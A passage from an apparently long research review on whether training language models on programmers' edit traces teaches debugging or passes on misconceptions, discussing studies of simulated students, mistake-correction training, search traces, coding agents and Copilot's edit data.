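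That doesn't make the thoughts accurate. GPT-5 wrote them knowing what the student did next, and nobody asked the students. To evaluate the trained models, the researchers split each generated thought into separate claims and had a judge check how many of them matched the student's real edit. The share was 49 to 52 percent on familiar exercises and 56 to 58 percent on new ones. The best prompted models reached 50 and 56 percent, so training on thoughts added very little by this measure. And a thought can match an edit perfectly while giving the wrong reason for it. A student who divides by n − 1 because of a statistics class and one who thinks `len` counts an extra item would both satisfy a claim like "I'll subtract one from the length". (The section "Whether models acquire programmers' misconceptions" covers tests that look for a particular false belief.)

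GPT-5 did worst at reproducing students' pass rates, but the thoughts it generated matched its code 98 to 99 percent of the time. A simulated student can therefore give a coherent account of its edits that bears little resemblance to how any student worked.

The Air Force Academy experiments also leave out much of what beginners go through, because Koutcheme and colleagues dropped the attempts that didn't compile and the students who never passed a test. Of the 1,000 test traces, 981 end with a perfect grade. The models had almost no examples of a student giving up, and the evaluation hardly measures whether they can reproduce it. A teacher who used the models to try out a tutoring system would mostly be testing it on simulated students who were going to succeed anyway.

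## Whether training on mistakes and corrections teaches debugging

A coding model should get better at repairing failures, whereas a simulated student should fail where a real student does. Training on traces full of mistakes and repairs could teach the model which patch usually follows an error, or to check its work and go back when a check fails. It could also teach diagnosis, which means finding the cause of a failure by forming explanations and testing them. Any of these can produce a correct repair, so the number of correct repairs doesn't show which one the model has learned.

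### Changing the feedback

In the averaging example, the first version returned 2.0 for the list 2, 4, 6 because the loop kept only the last number. A model that has learned the usual patch would replace `total = n` with `total = total + n`. A model with the checking habit might change the divisor, undo the change when the test fails, and try something else. A model that diagnoses the bug could run the function on 6, 4, 2. If only the divisor were wrong, the answer would still be 2.0, because the sum doesn't depend on order. If the loop kept only the last number, the answer would be 2 divided by 3, or about 0.67.

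A researcher could tell these models apart by giving them false feedback and watching the next edit:

| What the model learned | The test is reported as passed | The reversed list is reported to give 2.0, not 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| The usual patch | Same edit | Same edit |
| Checking and going back | Stops | Revises as before |
| Diagnosis | Stops, or questions the result | Suspects the divisor, not the loop |

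As with the Pencil Code repairs, a fair test would need kinds of bugs that are absent from the training data.

### Student edits as patches

Heickal and Lan (2025), in *Learning Code-Edit Embedding to Model Student Debugging Behavior*, trained a model to represent each edit between two submissions as a vector. They used the 17 exercises with test cases from an introductory Java course. They labelled two edits to the same exercise as similar if both students passed the same tests before the edit and the same tests after it. If d is the distance between the two vectors, the loss is d² for a similar pair and max(0, m − d)² for a dissimilar pair, which pushes dissimilar edits apart until they are a chosen distance m from each other.

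The researchers suggested a next step for a new student by finding an earlier student's edit that had changed the test results in the desired way and applying it to the new student's program. The resulting code passed exactly the intended tests 56 percent of the time. GPT-4o's code did so only 2 percent of the time, largely because it passed every test in 79 percent of cases. The prompted models similarly solved exercises too early.

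Test results are a crude way to decide whether two edits are similar. In the averaging example, changing the divisor took the student from failing both tests to passing the empty-list test. Adding a proper check for an empty list would have done the same, so the accidental fix and the proper one would get the same label under this scheme.

Heickal and Lan also grouped the edits automatically and asked GPT-4o to describe the groups. It described one group as students correcting off-by-one errors, and the paper gives examples from three exercises. The first looks like a repair. In the second, a loop searching for the letter "y" already stopped one character before the end of the text, and the student's edit made it stop two characters before. In the third, the student changed a 5 to a 4 in code that needs to skip the word "bread", which has five letters. The grouped edits look alike, but two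 of the three examples contradict GPT-4o's description of them as corrections.

### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

People usually delete the errors they notice while writing, so published text rarely shows an error followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore generated their own examples using artificial school maths problems. In these problems some quantities depend on others, and each solution works out one quantity at a time. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

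The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into correct solutions and put a marker meaning "go back" immediately after each one. At an error rate of r, a step has one or more inserted mistakes with probability r, two or more with probability r², and so on. The average number of mistakes per step is r / (1 − r), which is one when r is 0.5.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2, How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade ..." compares small models trained from scratch on solutions with and without corrected mistakes. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that saw mistakes saw fewer problems. In one version of the task, the training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy was 78 percent after training without mistakes and 94 percent after training with an error rate of 0.5.

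The table gives average accuracy across all the test sets, with an error rate of 0.2 wherever the data contained mistakes:

| Training | Model predicts the mistakes | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no mistakes | 91.8% (no mistakes to predict) | – |
| From scratch, with mistakes | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| From scratch, with "fake" mistakes | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| No mistakes, then smallest LoRA adjustment on mistakes | 85.2% | 90.5% |
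| No mistakes, then largest LoRA adjustment on mistakes | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| No mistakes, then full training on mistakes | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Learning to predict mistakes probably did so little harm because the mistakes were random, like the scattered errors that greedy decoding removes. Ye and colleagues' models, trained on data with an error rate of 0.2, went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

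Human errors are often shared, so masking may matter more for student traces than it did here.

The experiments also tested detecting mistakes separately from correcting them. The researchers trained a small probe on the internal numbers of a model whose training data contained no mistakes. The probe could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model made a mistake, the probe detected it about 60 percent of the time, right after the model named the quantity. The preceding paper in the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that many such mistakes are systematic and that a probe can detect some of them before the model writes its first step.

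But detecting mistakes did not help much. When the researchers used a probe to decide whether the model should make another random attempt, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose only from 78 to 80 percent. Training on mistakes and corrections raised it to about 95 percent. The secondary pupils had a similar difficulty, since they could locate errors in Python but not fix them.

The simulated students in the previous section were also trained with LoRA or a close variant. If the LoRA results apply to them, such training is a poor way to teach a model to correct errors. The results may not apply, because Ye and colleagues started from small models that had never seen a correction. Current coding models have seen many, so a small adjustment might be enough to bring out an ability they already have.

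The fake mistakes came from moving a later step of the solution to an earlier position and marking it as an error. Some of these steps were not errors, because the model could already have worked them out at that point. They still helped nearly as much as real mistakes, apparently by teaching the model not to skip steps. So for this task, the researchers didn't need to know what mistakes people or models make.

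These models learned to go back, but the task required very little diagnosis. There was only one kind of mistake, and the correction always came immediately after it. A bug, though, often has no visible effect until much later. In the averaging function, the fault is in the loop, but the student sees only the wrong number at the end.

### Searching on the page

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained models on whole searches, including the dead ends. They used Countdown, a game in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. In one of the paper's search records, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search goes through about 30 intermediate positions before finding that 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

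Twelve simple search programs generated 500,000 such records, only 57 percent of which reached the target. The researchers trained a model with 250 million weights on these records, and another on a direct, correct solution to each of the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on search records solved 51.3 percent and the one trained on direct solutions solved 25.7 percent, even though the search records contained far fewer correct solutions.

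Part of the gain comes from having more tries, because the search model could write out many combinations and succeeded if a correct solution appeared anywhere in its output. It was slightly less accurate than the average of the twelve programs it imitated. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved about 4 percent of a set of difficult problems that none of those programs could solve.

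Search records can also run to 60,000 tokens with five starting numbers instead of four. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), the search programs used rules of thumb to keep their records short, which made the searches less successful. Edit traces of large projects would have a similar problem with length.

Countdown rewards checking and going back, but a dead end in the game rules out only one branch of the search. In debugging, a well-chosen experiment can rule out a whole group of explanations, as reversing the list does in the averaging example. A model could therefore become good at Countdown without learning to choose experiments.

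### Habits that reinforcement learning can use

A habit of checking its work may help a model more in later training than it does right away. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models with 3 billion weights each the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly poor accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent. Before the training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

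To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked examples before giving it the same reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the examples to include habits such as backtracking. This version of Llama did about as well as Qwen. Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35 percent when the reasoning in the examples was left empty or replaced with meaningless tokens of the same length, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

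Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, provided they contained the habits of checking and backtracking. A possible explanation is that the examples get the model to try these habits, and the reward then strengthens them when they lead to a correct answer.

This suggests that developers may lose useful training data when they discard every edit trace that ends in failure. A student who tests sensibly and runs out of time could still provide a good example. But Claude wrote the wrong-answer examples specifically to show useful habits, whereas a failed student trace may show only a series of guesses, so developers would need to select traces for how the student worked.

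Gandhi and colleagues also found that checking and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from mathematical web text. They selected documents that contained these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama model also matched Qwen, while training on a matched set without the habits gave little improvement. The researchers expect the same principle to apply to coding but did not test it.

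Papers from 2026 still use these categories. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model to classify each step of another model's reasoning. A step counts as verification only if it checks a result already computed, and as backtracking only if it abandons a failed line of reasoning for another. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a language model to count similar behaviours across a whole piece of reasoning. Such counts are a reasonable measure of habit, but a model that checked the wrong thing and then guessed again would score well on both verification and backtracking. The counts can also miss checks that a model doesn't write down. Late in its Countdown training, for example, Qwen stopped explaining why an attempt had failed and moved on to the next one.

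### Learning what a program does when it runs

Diagnosis depends on knowing what a program did, and an execution trace supplies this without any human record. It lists the lines that ran and the values of the variables at each point. For the first version of the averaging function, the important part would be:

```text
total = 0
n = 2, total = 2
n = 4, total = 4
n = 6, total = 6
return 2.0
```

The total should have been 12 by the end, and the trace shows it being replaced at every step.

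Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to predict a program's next state in a debugger, given the code, the current state and an action such as stepping to the next line or jumping to a breakpoint. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, got the whole state right more than 90 percent of the time for the main forward actions. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what short Python functions return, it scored 83.2 percent when the prompt pointed to the return line. Without that hint it scored 77.9 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the model it started from, which had already been trained on execution traces in another format.

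Most of the remaining errors were in variable values, which programmers often use a debugger to check. Accuracy also fell when the model had to skip more of the program's steps at once. A wrong prediction could lead to a wrong repair, so running the program is safer when possible.

The models can also work backwards from a later state to predict an earlier state or an input. People often debug this way, starting from a wrong result. But many inputs can lead to the same result, so the prediction is only one plausible history.

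A program chose the debugger actions in Beck and colleagues' training data at random, with fixed probabilities, so the data did not include anyone debugging. The models learned to predict what a breakpoint would reveal, but not to choose where to put one. The researchers explain that they wanted to model how programs behave, not to imitate experts, and they leave program repair for later work.

### How coding agents debug

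Agent trajectories do include decisions about where to look, though the decisions are a model's own. In *MINDFORGE*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2027) had the model GLM-5.2 rebuild command-line programs using only a compiled copy and its documentation. They collected 1,001 runs and used a rule-based program to identify the activities in each one. Verification appeared in 83.7 percent of runs. Among the 736 runs with an observed failure, 80.8 percent included some attempt to locate a bug and 85.2 percent included a fix. So in at least 4 percent of these runs, the rule-based program detected a fix but no attempt to locate the bug.

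The researchers then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on these runs. On ProgramBench, a benchmark of similar rebuilding tasks, its average share of tests passed rose from 38.0 to 49.5 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of real bug reports it solved rose from 68.8 to 73.8 percent. The training runs covered design, writing and testing as well as debugging, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from debugging.

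One of the paper's measures is how often an agent edits its program immediately after a command fails. The rate rose from 31.8 to 48.8 percent with fine-tuning, compared with 64.0 percent for GLM-5.2 and 70.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues treat a higher rate as a sign of discipline. It could equally be a sign of tinkering, since a student who changes something after every failure would score close to 100 percent, while Vessey's experts, who read a lot before making a repair, would score badly.

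The researchers also removed malformed tool calls from the runs and had GLM-5.2 rewrite any later reasoning that referred to them. This made the runs more coherent but deleted examples of the agent noticing a mistake and recovering, which are similar to the examples that helped the models in the maths experiments. The bugs the agent wrote into its programs and its fixes for them stayed in the data.

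*SWE-Trail* examined an agent's five separate attempts at each of 300 issues from software projects. When all five failed, any two of them tended to edit nearly the same files, with an average overlap of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was complete for 93 of the 198 issues where the researchers could calculate it. This resembles the behavior of the novices who settled on one explanation and stuck to it. However, the agent may have found the right files each time and failed for some other reason.

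The researchers used these earlier attempts to collect better ones. At a point where earlier attempts had gone wrong or disagreed, their system briefly tried two possible next actions, such as reading more code or running the tests, from the same starting state. The agent continued from whichever action gave better evidence, without seeing the earlier attempts. A large model trained on the new attempts solved 2.33 percentage points more issues on SWE-bench Multilingual than one trained on ordinary attempts.

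Without the earlier attempts, the same system still produced 37 more successful runs than ordinary sampling, but training on those runs added only 0.11 points. The number of solved issues therefore poorly predicted how much a model would learn from the runs. The benefit of using the earlier attempts is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two versions extends from −0.2 to 4.6 points.

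Neither team gave the same tasks to human programmers, so their results allow only a loose comparison with experts. The agents checked their work often, and most looked for a bug before or while fixing it. There is less evidence that they are as willing as experts to drop an explanation that doesn't fit. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same bugs and record which explanations they considered, as well as which files they changed.

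### What human traces could add

A model can learn from tests whether a program works, and from execution traces what the program did. Developers can generate both in very large amounts without recording anyone at work. The maths and Countdown experiments suggest that developers can also use artificial mistakes to teach a model to check its work and backtrack.

Human edit traces have a clearer advantage as a source of realistic errors, which may be why models trained on them did better than models trained on synthetic traces in the Pencil Code repair test. But learning where people make mistakes and what they usually change is closer to learning patches than to learning how to diagnose bugs.

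To teach diagnosis, a record of human debugging would need to show what the person chose to look at and what they expected to see. Edit traces show little of either, apart from temporary print statements. Recordings of debugger sessions would show much more, since each breakpoint reflects a guess about where the fault might be.

Researchers could use such recordings to replace the random actions in the neural debugger's training data. They could train one model on breakpoints chosen at random, a second on breakpoints that programmers chose in the same programs, and a third by reinforcement learning that rewards finding a fault in few steps. All three would look for unfamiliar kinds of bugs with a limited number of breakpoints. If the second model did better than the first, the programmers' choices would have taught it something about where to look. If the third did as well as the second,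 machine feedback could have taught the same skill without the programmers' choices.

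## Whether models acquire programmers' misconceptions

A programmer with a misconception, a stable false belief about what code does when it runs, can work carefully and still repeat the same error. Edit traces contain many such errors. A model trained on these traces might acquire the false beliefs behind the errors, or only learn which mistakes people make.

### The machine a beginner has to imagine

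Nobody can watch a program run directly, so programmers have to imagine it. In 1986 Benedict du Boulay gave the name "notional machine" to what learners are trying to control, an idealised computer that follows the rules of a programming language. A learner forms a mental model of this machine, and the model can be wrong. (Some writers use "notional machine" for the mental model itself.)

People can write working code while holding a wrong mental model of how it runs. Bayman and Mayer (1983), in *A Diagnosis of Beginning Programmers' Misconceptions of BASIC Programming Statements*, tested 30 undergraduates who had learned BASIC from a self-paced manual. The students did adequately on program-writing tests but had a wide range of misconceptions about what the computer does when it executes the statements they had learned.

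Some misconceptions don't depend on the programming language. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, found three kinds in learners from primary school to college: parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism. Chandler (2014), in *Conceptual understandings of novice programmers*, explains parallelism as the assumption that different lines of a program can be active at once. Intentionality is the belief that the program has foresight, and egocentrism is the assumption that the computer will fill in what the programmer meant but didn't write. Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the idea that a hidden mind inside the language interprets the code intelligently.

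A language model can make similar errors for other reasons. Suppose a function called `average` returns the sum. A student who expects an average may think the computer understands the name, while a model may predict an average because functions with that name usually return one.

The ProgMiscon catalogue collects false beliefs about particular programming languages. *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions* (2021), by the catalogue's creators Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues, defines a programming language misconception as a statement that one can disprove from the language's syntax and semantics alone. By this definition, an off-by-one error is not a misconception. It may come from believing that arrays start at 1, or it may be a slip. In 2021 the catalogue had 198 entries for Java, JavaScript and Python, though 23 of them did not fit the definition.

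Chiodini and colleagues built their catalogue of misconceptions mainly from what students did and said, using oral exams, students' written summaries of their reading and 38 hours of recorded sessions. An edit trace includes some of what students did but nothing they said, so it lacks much of that evidence.

A belief can also be true in one language and false in another. In Python, `5 == 5 == 5` is true because Python checks that all three values are equal. JavaScript compares the result of the first comparison with the last 5, and gives false. A model trained on both languages could apply one language's rule to the other without copying anyone's misconception.

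### A false belief about `and`

One entry in the catalogue is the belief that `and` always evaluates both of its sides. In fact, as Tim Peters (2019) explained on Python's issue tracker, Python evaluates the left side first and skips the right side if the left is false. This function depends on that rule:

```python
def high_average(numbers):
    return len(numbers) > 0 and sum(numbers) / len(numbers) > 50
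```

For an empty list, the left side is false, so Python never attempts the division and the function returns `False`. A student with the misconception would expect a crash from dividing by zero, and might write this instead:

```python
def high_average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) > 0:
        if sum(numbers) / len(numbers) > 50:
            return True
    return False
```

This version works just as well. Someone who understands `and` perfectly might also write it, because they find it easier to read.

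The same belief can cause a bug in another program. Suppose a website has two functions that check a form, and each prints a message and returns `False` if it finds a problem. The student writes `if check_name(form) and check_age(form):` and expects a user with an invalid name and age to see both messages. The user sees only the message about the name, because Python skips the second check.

Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *McMining*, call misconceptions harmful if they cause a bug and benign if they don't. They also point out that a single buggy program is evidence only of a potential misconception. The more programs by one student show the same pattern, the more likely the student is to hold the misconception.

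One study tested whether language models could identify misconceptions from sets of four to eight programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had introduced most of the misconceptions by rewriting correct solutions. The best model gave the right result for 82.0 percent of the sets when it read each set as a whole. But it was right for only 59.3 percent of the sets in which every program was correct, so it often reported misconceptions that weren't there. A researcher who used such a tool to look for misconceptions in a coding model's output would need to allow for these false positives.

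### Four behaviours that can look alike

A model can reproduce a programmer's mistake without sharing the belief behind it. For the misconception about `and`, the possibilities are:

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Makes the same error | Joins the two form checks with `and`, although both messages should appear |
| Predicts a person's error | Reads a student's earlier programs and predicts that the student will join the checks with `and` |
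| Acts out the belief on request | Says that `high_average([])` crashes when told to answer as a student with this misconception |
| Relies on the belief when asked for the correct answer | Says that `high_average([])` crashes, and makes matching errors in other programs |

A model has a misconception only if it relies on the false belief when asked for the correct answer. An experienced teacher can predict and act out students' mistakes without sharing the misconceptions behind them. Even an expert can accidentally join the two checks with `and`, because programmers usually write pairs of conditions that way.

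### Asking models to adopt a misconception

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested 13 models on the 30 Python misconceptions in ProgMiscon. Claude Fable 5 wrote a multiple-choice question and a true/false question for each misconception, and the researchers checked them and had four revised. The multiple-choice question about `and` uses an empty list and a condition that checks whether the list is non-empty before looking at its first element. One wrong option is the error Python would raise if it evaluated both sides.

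When asked only for the right answer, all six Claude and GPT-5.6 models got all 60 questions right. They showed none of the 30 misconceptions on this test, although two questions per misconception can't rule out errors in less familiar programs. The two smallest Qwen models each got 10 questions wrong. The published scores don't show how many of those answers matched the misconception, so the mistakes could reflect false beliefs or just difficulty following the code.

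The researchers then told each model to answer as someone with the misconception. Claude Opus 5 chose the matching answer 96.7 percent of the time. The results for the Qwen models depended on whether the model specialised in code:

| Size | Coding model followed the misconception | General model followed the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | 45.0% | 86.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 55.0% | 61.7% |
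| 7 billion weights | 53.4% | 38.3% |

Yeltekin and Bauer suggest that coding models have trained on so much correct code that a description of a misconception can't overcome their bias towards correct answers. They found that the 30B coding model's reasoning began by assuming the misconception and then switched to solving the question.

That describes what the 30B model did, but the comparison across sizes doesn't support the explanation very well. If training on code were the cause, the coding model should do worse at every size. At 14B the gap is only four questions out of 60, and at 7B the coding model followed the misconception on nine more questions than the general one. If we treat the models' answers as independent, the 7B gap is less than two standard errors, so the reversal may be due to chance. The 30B gap of 25 questions is much too large to be due to chance.

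A difference in reasoning may instead explain the 30B result. Qwen3-Coder 30B has no separate reasoning stage, while some versions of the general Qwen3 30B do. Working out what a false rule implies takes several steps, so extra reasoning could help a model stay in the role. Yeltekin and Bauer also conclude that reasoning ability matters. A cleaner test would continue training one model on correct code and compare its answers before and after, using the same reasoning settings.

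A model can also choose the misconception's answer without working through the misconception. A true/false question has one wrong answer, and a four-option question has three. A model that ignored the description and picked wrong answers at random would match the misconception on all 30 true/false questions and at least a third of the others, or about 67 percent overall. The best models score well above this, so they were probably using the description. All three coding models score below it, mainly because they often gave the correct answer.

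### Predicting students' errors

A model fine-tuned on students' code can also keep most of its tendency to write correct programs. In *KASER*, Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on students' first attempts at Java and Python exercises. They gave the model an estimate of how well each student had mastered the relevant skills, but it often wrote correct code where the student had made a mistake. On one exercise, it solved the problem for three students whose estimated skills ranged from weak to strong.

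The researchers measured how well the model predicted errors by dividing the number of errors found in both the student's program and the model's by the number found in either. Suppose the student's program has a missing `return` and a wrong comparison, and the model's has a missing `return` and an off-by-one error. They share one of three errors, so the score is about 0.33. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.115 on the Java exercises and 0.153 on the Python ones.

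Duan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward programs that resembled the student's code, contained the same errors and differed from the model's other attempts. This raised the scores to 0.157 and 0.178. Syntax errors remained the hardest to reproduce, probably because the original model rarely makes them.

The model predicted the errors of a whole class much better than those of individual students. On Java exercises it had not trained on, the errors in its programs had an overlap of 0.750 with the students' errors. It could anticipate most of the ways students would go wrong, but a list of common errors for each exercise could do much of the same. It could not predict which student would make which mistake, which it would need to do to predict an individual's misconceptions.

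Prompted models can also produce errors that look convincing without matching students' errors very closely. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to write faulty programs for 37 exercises. Each program had to compile and contain exactly one logical error. They then counted the changes needed to turn each program's syntax tree, a diagram of its structure, into that of the nearest real student program. With each model's best prompting method, the average was about 16 changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and 81 for GPT-5.

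The distances generally grew on exercises where students had struggled more, measured by the number of submissions. More submissions should make it easier to find a close match, so the true drift may be larger than it appears. But harder exercises may also need longer programs, which leave room for more differences. Keramati and colleagues didn't adjust the distances for length, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from less realistic errors.

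Two of the researchers also judged programs without knowing who had written them. They judged 83.7 percent of the model-written programs to be human-written, and rated model errors as more plausible than real students' errors, at 4.27 against 3.78 out of 5. The 83.7 percent figure means little by itself, because the paper doesn't report how often they judged human-written programs to be human-written. They would get a similar figure if they called nearly every program human-written.

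In the ratings, which are more informative, faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68 percent of the models' errors but only 37 percent of the students'. Many student programs contained several faults or took the wrong approach, which made them harder to attribute to a single misconception. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice". This idealisation comes partly from the instructions to include one clear error per program.

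### Training a model on a false rule

The most direct evidence on whether training can give a model a misconception comes from algebra. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a Llama model to solve at least 90 percent of a set of linear equations. They then trained copies of it on solutions that applied a false rule from research on schoolchildren's errors. One such rule is to add the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so 3x = 2(x + 4) becomes 3x = 2 + x + 4, and x comes out as 3 instead of 8.

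After 100 examples of this rule, the model solved 31.1 percent of the problems where the rule applied and 64.1 percent of the others. After 3,200 examples, the figures were 0.2 and 19.8 percent. A student with this misconception could still solve equations without brackets, but the model had lost much of that ability too.

Sonkar and colleagues report that adding a quarter as many correct solutions to the training data brought overall accuracy back up from 23 to 87 percent, while the model kept using the false rule more than 90 percent of the time where it applied. Both figures can't describe the same answers, because the rule applies to 4 of the 16 problem types, and a model that used it that often could solve at most about 78 percent of all problems correctly. The accuracy figure may cover only the problems that the rule doesn't affect. Or the model may have received some cue about whether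 to answer correctly, in which case it was using the false rule on request.

A follow-up, *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports the recovery as accuracy on the unaffected problems and finds the same pattern in three models. But when the researchers trained a model on ten false rules together, it learned to reproduce the rules while its overall accuracy rose from 93 to 98 percent. They suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell correct from incorrect reasoning.

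The ten-rule model had to solve every type of problem correctly when asked to, including those for which it had learned a false rule. It could therefore imitate the misconceptions without relying on them. The one-rule model comes closer to having a misconception, though it may have learned only what an answer to this kind of question looks like.

To check whether a model has acquired a misconception, a researcher could ask it whether x = 3 solves 3x = 2(x + 4). The left side is 9. A model that consistently adds the number outside the bracket instead of multiplying by it would calculate 2 + 7 on the right, also get 9, and accept the solution. A model that has only learned to produce wrong solutions would calculate 2 × 7, get 14, and reject it.

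Liu and colleagues also trained models on the final wrong answers without the steps. These models reproduced the false rules less than 30 percent of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. A final answer such as x = 3 gives little indication of where the error occurred.

This suggests that edit traces would pass on misconceptions more readily than finished code, but the comparison is loose. A final answer in algebra corresponds more closely to a program's output than to its code. Finished code still contains the wrong comparison or the misplaced `and` if nobody fixed it. The algebra solutions also show the false rule applied in every example, whereas an edit trace shows what a programmer changed.

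### Human errors in finished code

Finished code may be full of benign misconceptions, because they cause no failures that would prompt a fix. *When Test Cases Are Not Enough* (Da Silva and Caceffo, 2023) studies misconceptions in students' code that passes its tests. Programmers are more likely to notice and repair the faults that harmful misconceptions cause, so traces of the programming process should contain more of these misconceptions than finished code does. But the traces often include the repair too, which may teach a model to correct the error.

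Some harmful errors survive in published code, and models can reproduce them. Models also copy errors from their context. In the 2021 Codex experiment, the model failed some problems when the examples in its context were buggy but could solve them when the examples were correct, so those failures came from continuing the pattern rather than from a misconception.

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the influence of earlier errors depends on the model and the task. It was weak in models that reason before answering and on very simple tasks. A model with a false belief would rely on it even in a new conversation with no errors to copy.

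Guo and colleagues' models also repeated developers' bugs in Java files. These repetitions are harder to interpret because no buggy solutions to other problems came before them. A researcher could test for a misconception by taking each faulty line out of its file and asking the model what the line does. If the model described the line's behaviour correctly, a false belief about the language would be an unlikely cause of the bug.

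### An experiment on edit traces

No study covered here shows that training on edit traces gives a model misconceptions that training on finished code would not. Ross and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the Pencil Code data, but Duan and colleagues point out that this evaluation didn't cover students' errors. The studies of simulated students measured grades, code and errors, but didn't test what the models would produce when asked for the correct answer.

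A suitable experiment would start with students whose beliefs researchers had tested directly, since code alone can't reliably reveal them. Lu and Krishnamurthi, in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, provide an instrument for detecting several common ones, and researchers could write similar questions about `and`. They would then record the students' edits and train copies of one model on equal amounts of text from:

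- the full traces of students with the misconception
- the final programs of the same students
- the programs in those traces, shuffled so that their order is lost
- the full traces of students without the misconception

If the model trained on full traces acquired the misconception but the one trained on shuffled programs did not, the order of the edits would matter. If both acquired it, training on more faulty programs would be enough to cause it.

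The researchers would need to test all four behaviours separately. For the misconception itself, they could ask each model for the correct answer to questions like these, with no mention of students. Here `f()` is a function that prints a message and returns `True`:

| Expression | Does Python run `f()`? | Answer from a model with the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| `False and f()` | No | Yes |
| `True or f()` | No | Yes |
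| `True and f()` | Yes | Yes |
| `False & f()` | Yes | Yes |

The `or` question tests whether the belief extends to a related operator. The last two rows are controls, because `&` does evaluate both sides and `and` does so when the left side is true. A model that gets all four wrong has probably become worse at Python generally, like the algebra model that could no longer solve unaffected equations. The researchers should also have the models write programs such as the form check, to see whether their code matches their answers.

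Training a strong current model on traces would most likely improve its predictions of students' errors without changing its own answers. Such a model already handles these questions well, and a real class includes students with different beliefs, many of whom correct their mistakes. The risk seems greater for a small model trained mainly on students who share one misconception, with few correct programs in the data. Under similar conditions, a single false rule came to dominate the algebra model's answers.

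## Filtered developer edits and reconstructed histories

A company that sells a coding assistant filters recordings of developers before training on them, so that the model learns the useful parts of how people work without their misconceptions and detours. Other teams have an algorithm or a model make up an editing history for finished code instead of using recordings.

### From pull requests to live sessions

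GitHub's assistant, Copilot, includes a model that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. In a 2025 post, GitHub says it first trained this model on the company's own pull requests. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line someone was typing, and it often suggested nothing. In practice it did worse than an off-the-shelf language model.

GitHub attributes this to the data. Pull requests contain a developer's final changes, but not the order in which the developer made them, the abandoned rewrites, or the moments when the best suggestion would have been none. The model's lack of suggestions is therefore slightly puzzling, since its training data had almost no examples of leaving code alone. Perhaps half-typed code differed so much from that data that copying it unchanged was the safest prediction.

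GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers on its staff. A model fine-tuned on these sessions was the first to beat the off-the-shelf models. This suggests that live edits suit the task better than pull requests, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because GitHub also curated the new data carefully. The company found that a small set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less curated one.

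For later versions, GitHub added reinforcement learning and more examples in which the right answer is no edit. In live A/B tests against the version then in use, the May 2025 release showed 18.8 percent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2 percent. If that rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, they accepted about as many as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00) while seeing almost a fifth fewer. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning when not to suggest an edit, which a model can't learn from finished code.

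### What Microsoft's filters take out

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, describes a newer model in much more detail. It completes code at the cursor, edits nearby lines and makes related changes elsewhere. Its training data includes recorded sessions, converted data from earlier Copilot models, and some predictions from the teams' own models, which they used as correct answers.

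To turn a recording into training examples, a simulator replays the session, rebuilds the state of the files and takes the developer's next action as the correct answer. The teams also wanted the model to suggest several edits at once, so they lengthened some answers by adding earlier edits from the recording, working backwards. A language model judges each earlier edit and keeps it only if it serves the same purpose as the answer or leads logically into it.

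Suppose the averaging example from the first section were such a recording, with the student's last edit, which adds the check for an empty list, as the answer. Working backwards, the judge would probably accept the previous edit, which repairs the loop and restores the divisor, but should reject the one before that, which introduced the wrong divisor. The training example would then start from the broken second version, with the wrong edit in its history and the repair as part of the answer. The model would read the student's mistake but learn only to correct it, much as with loss masking.

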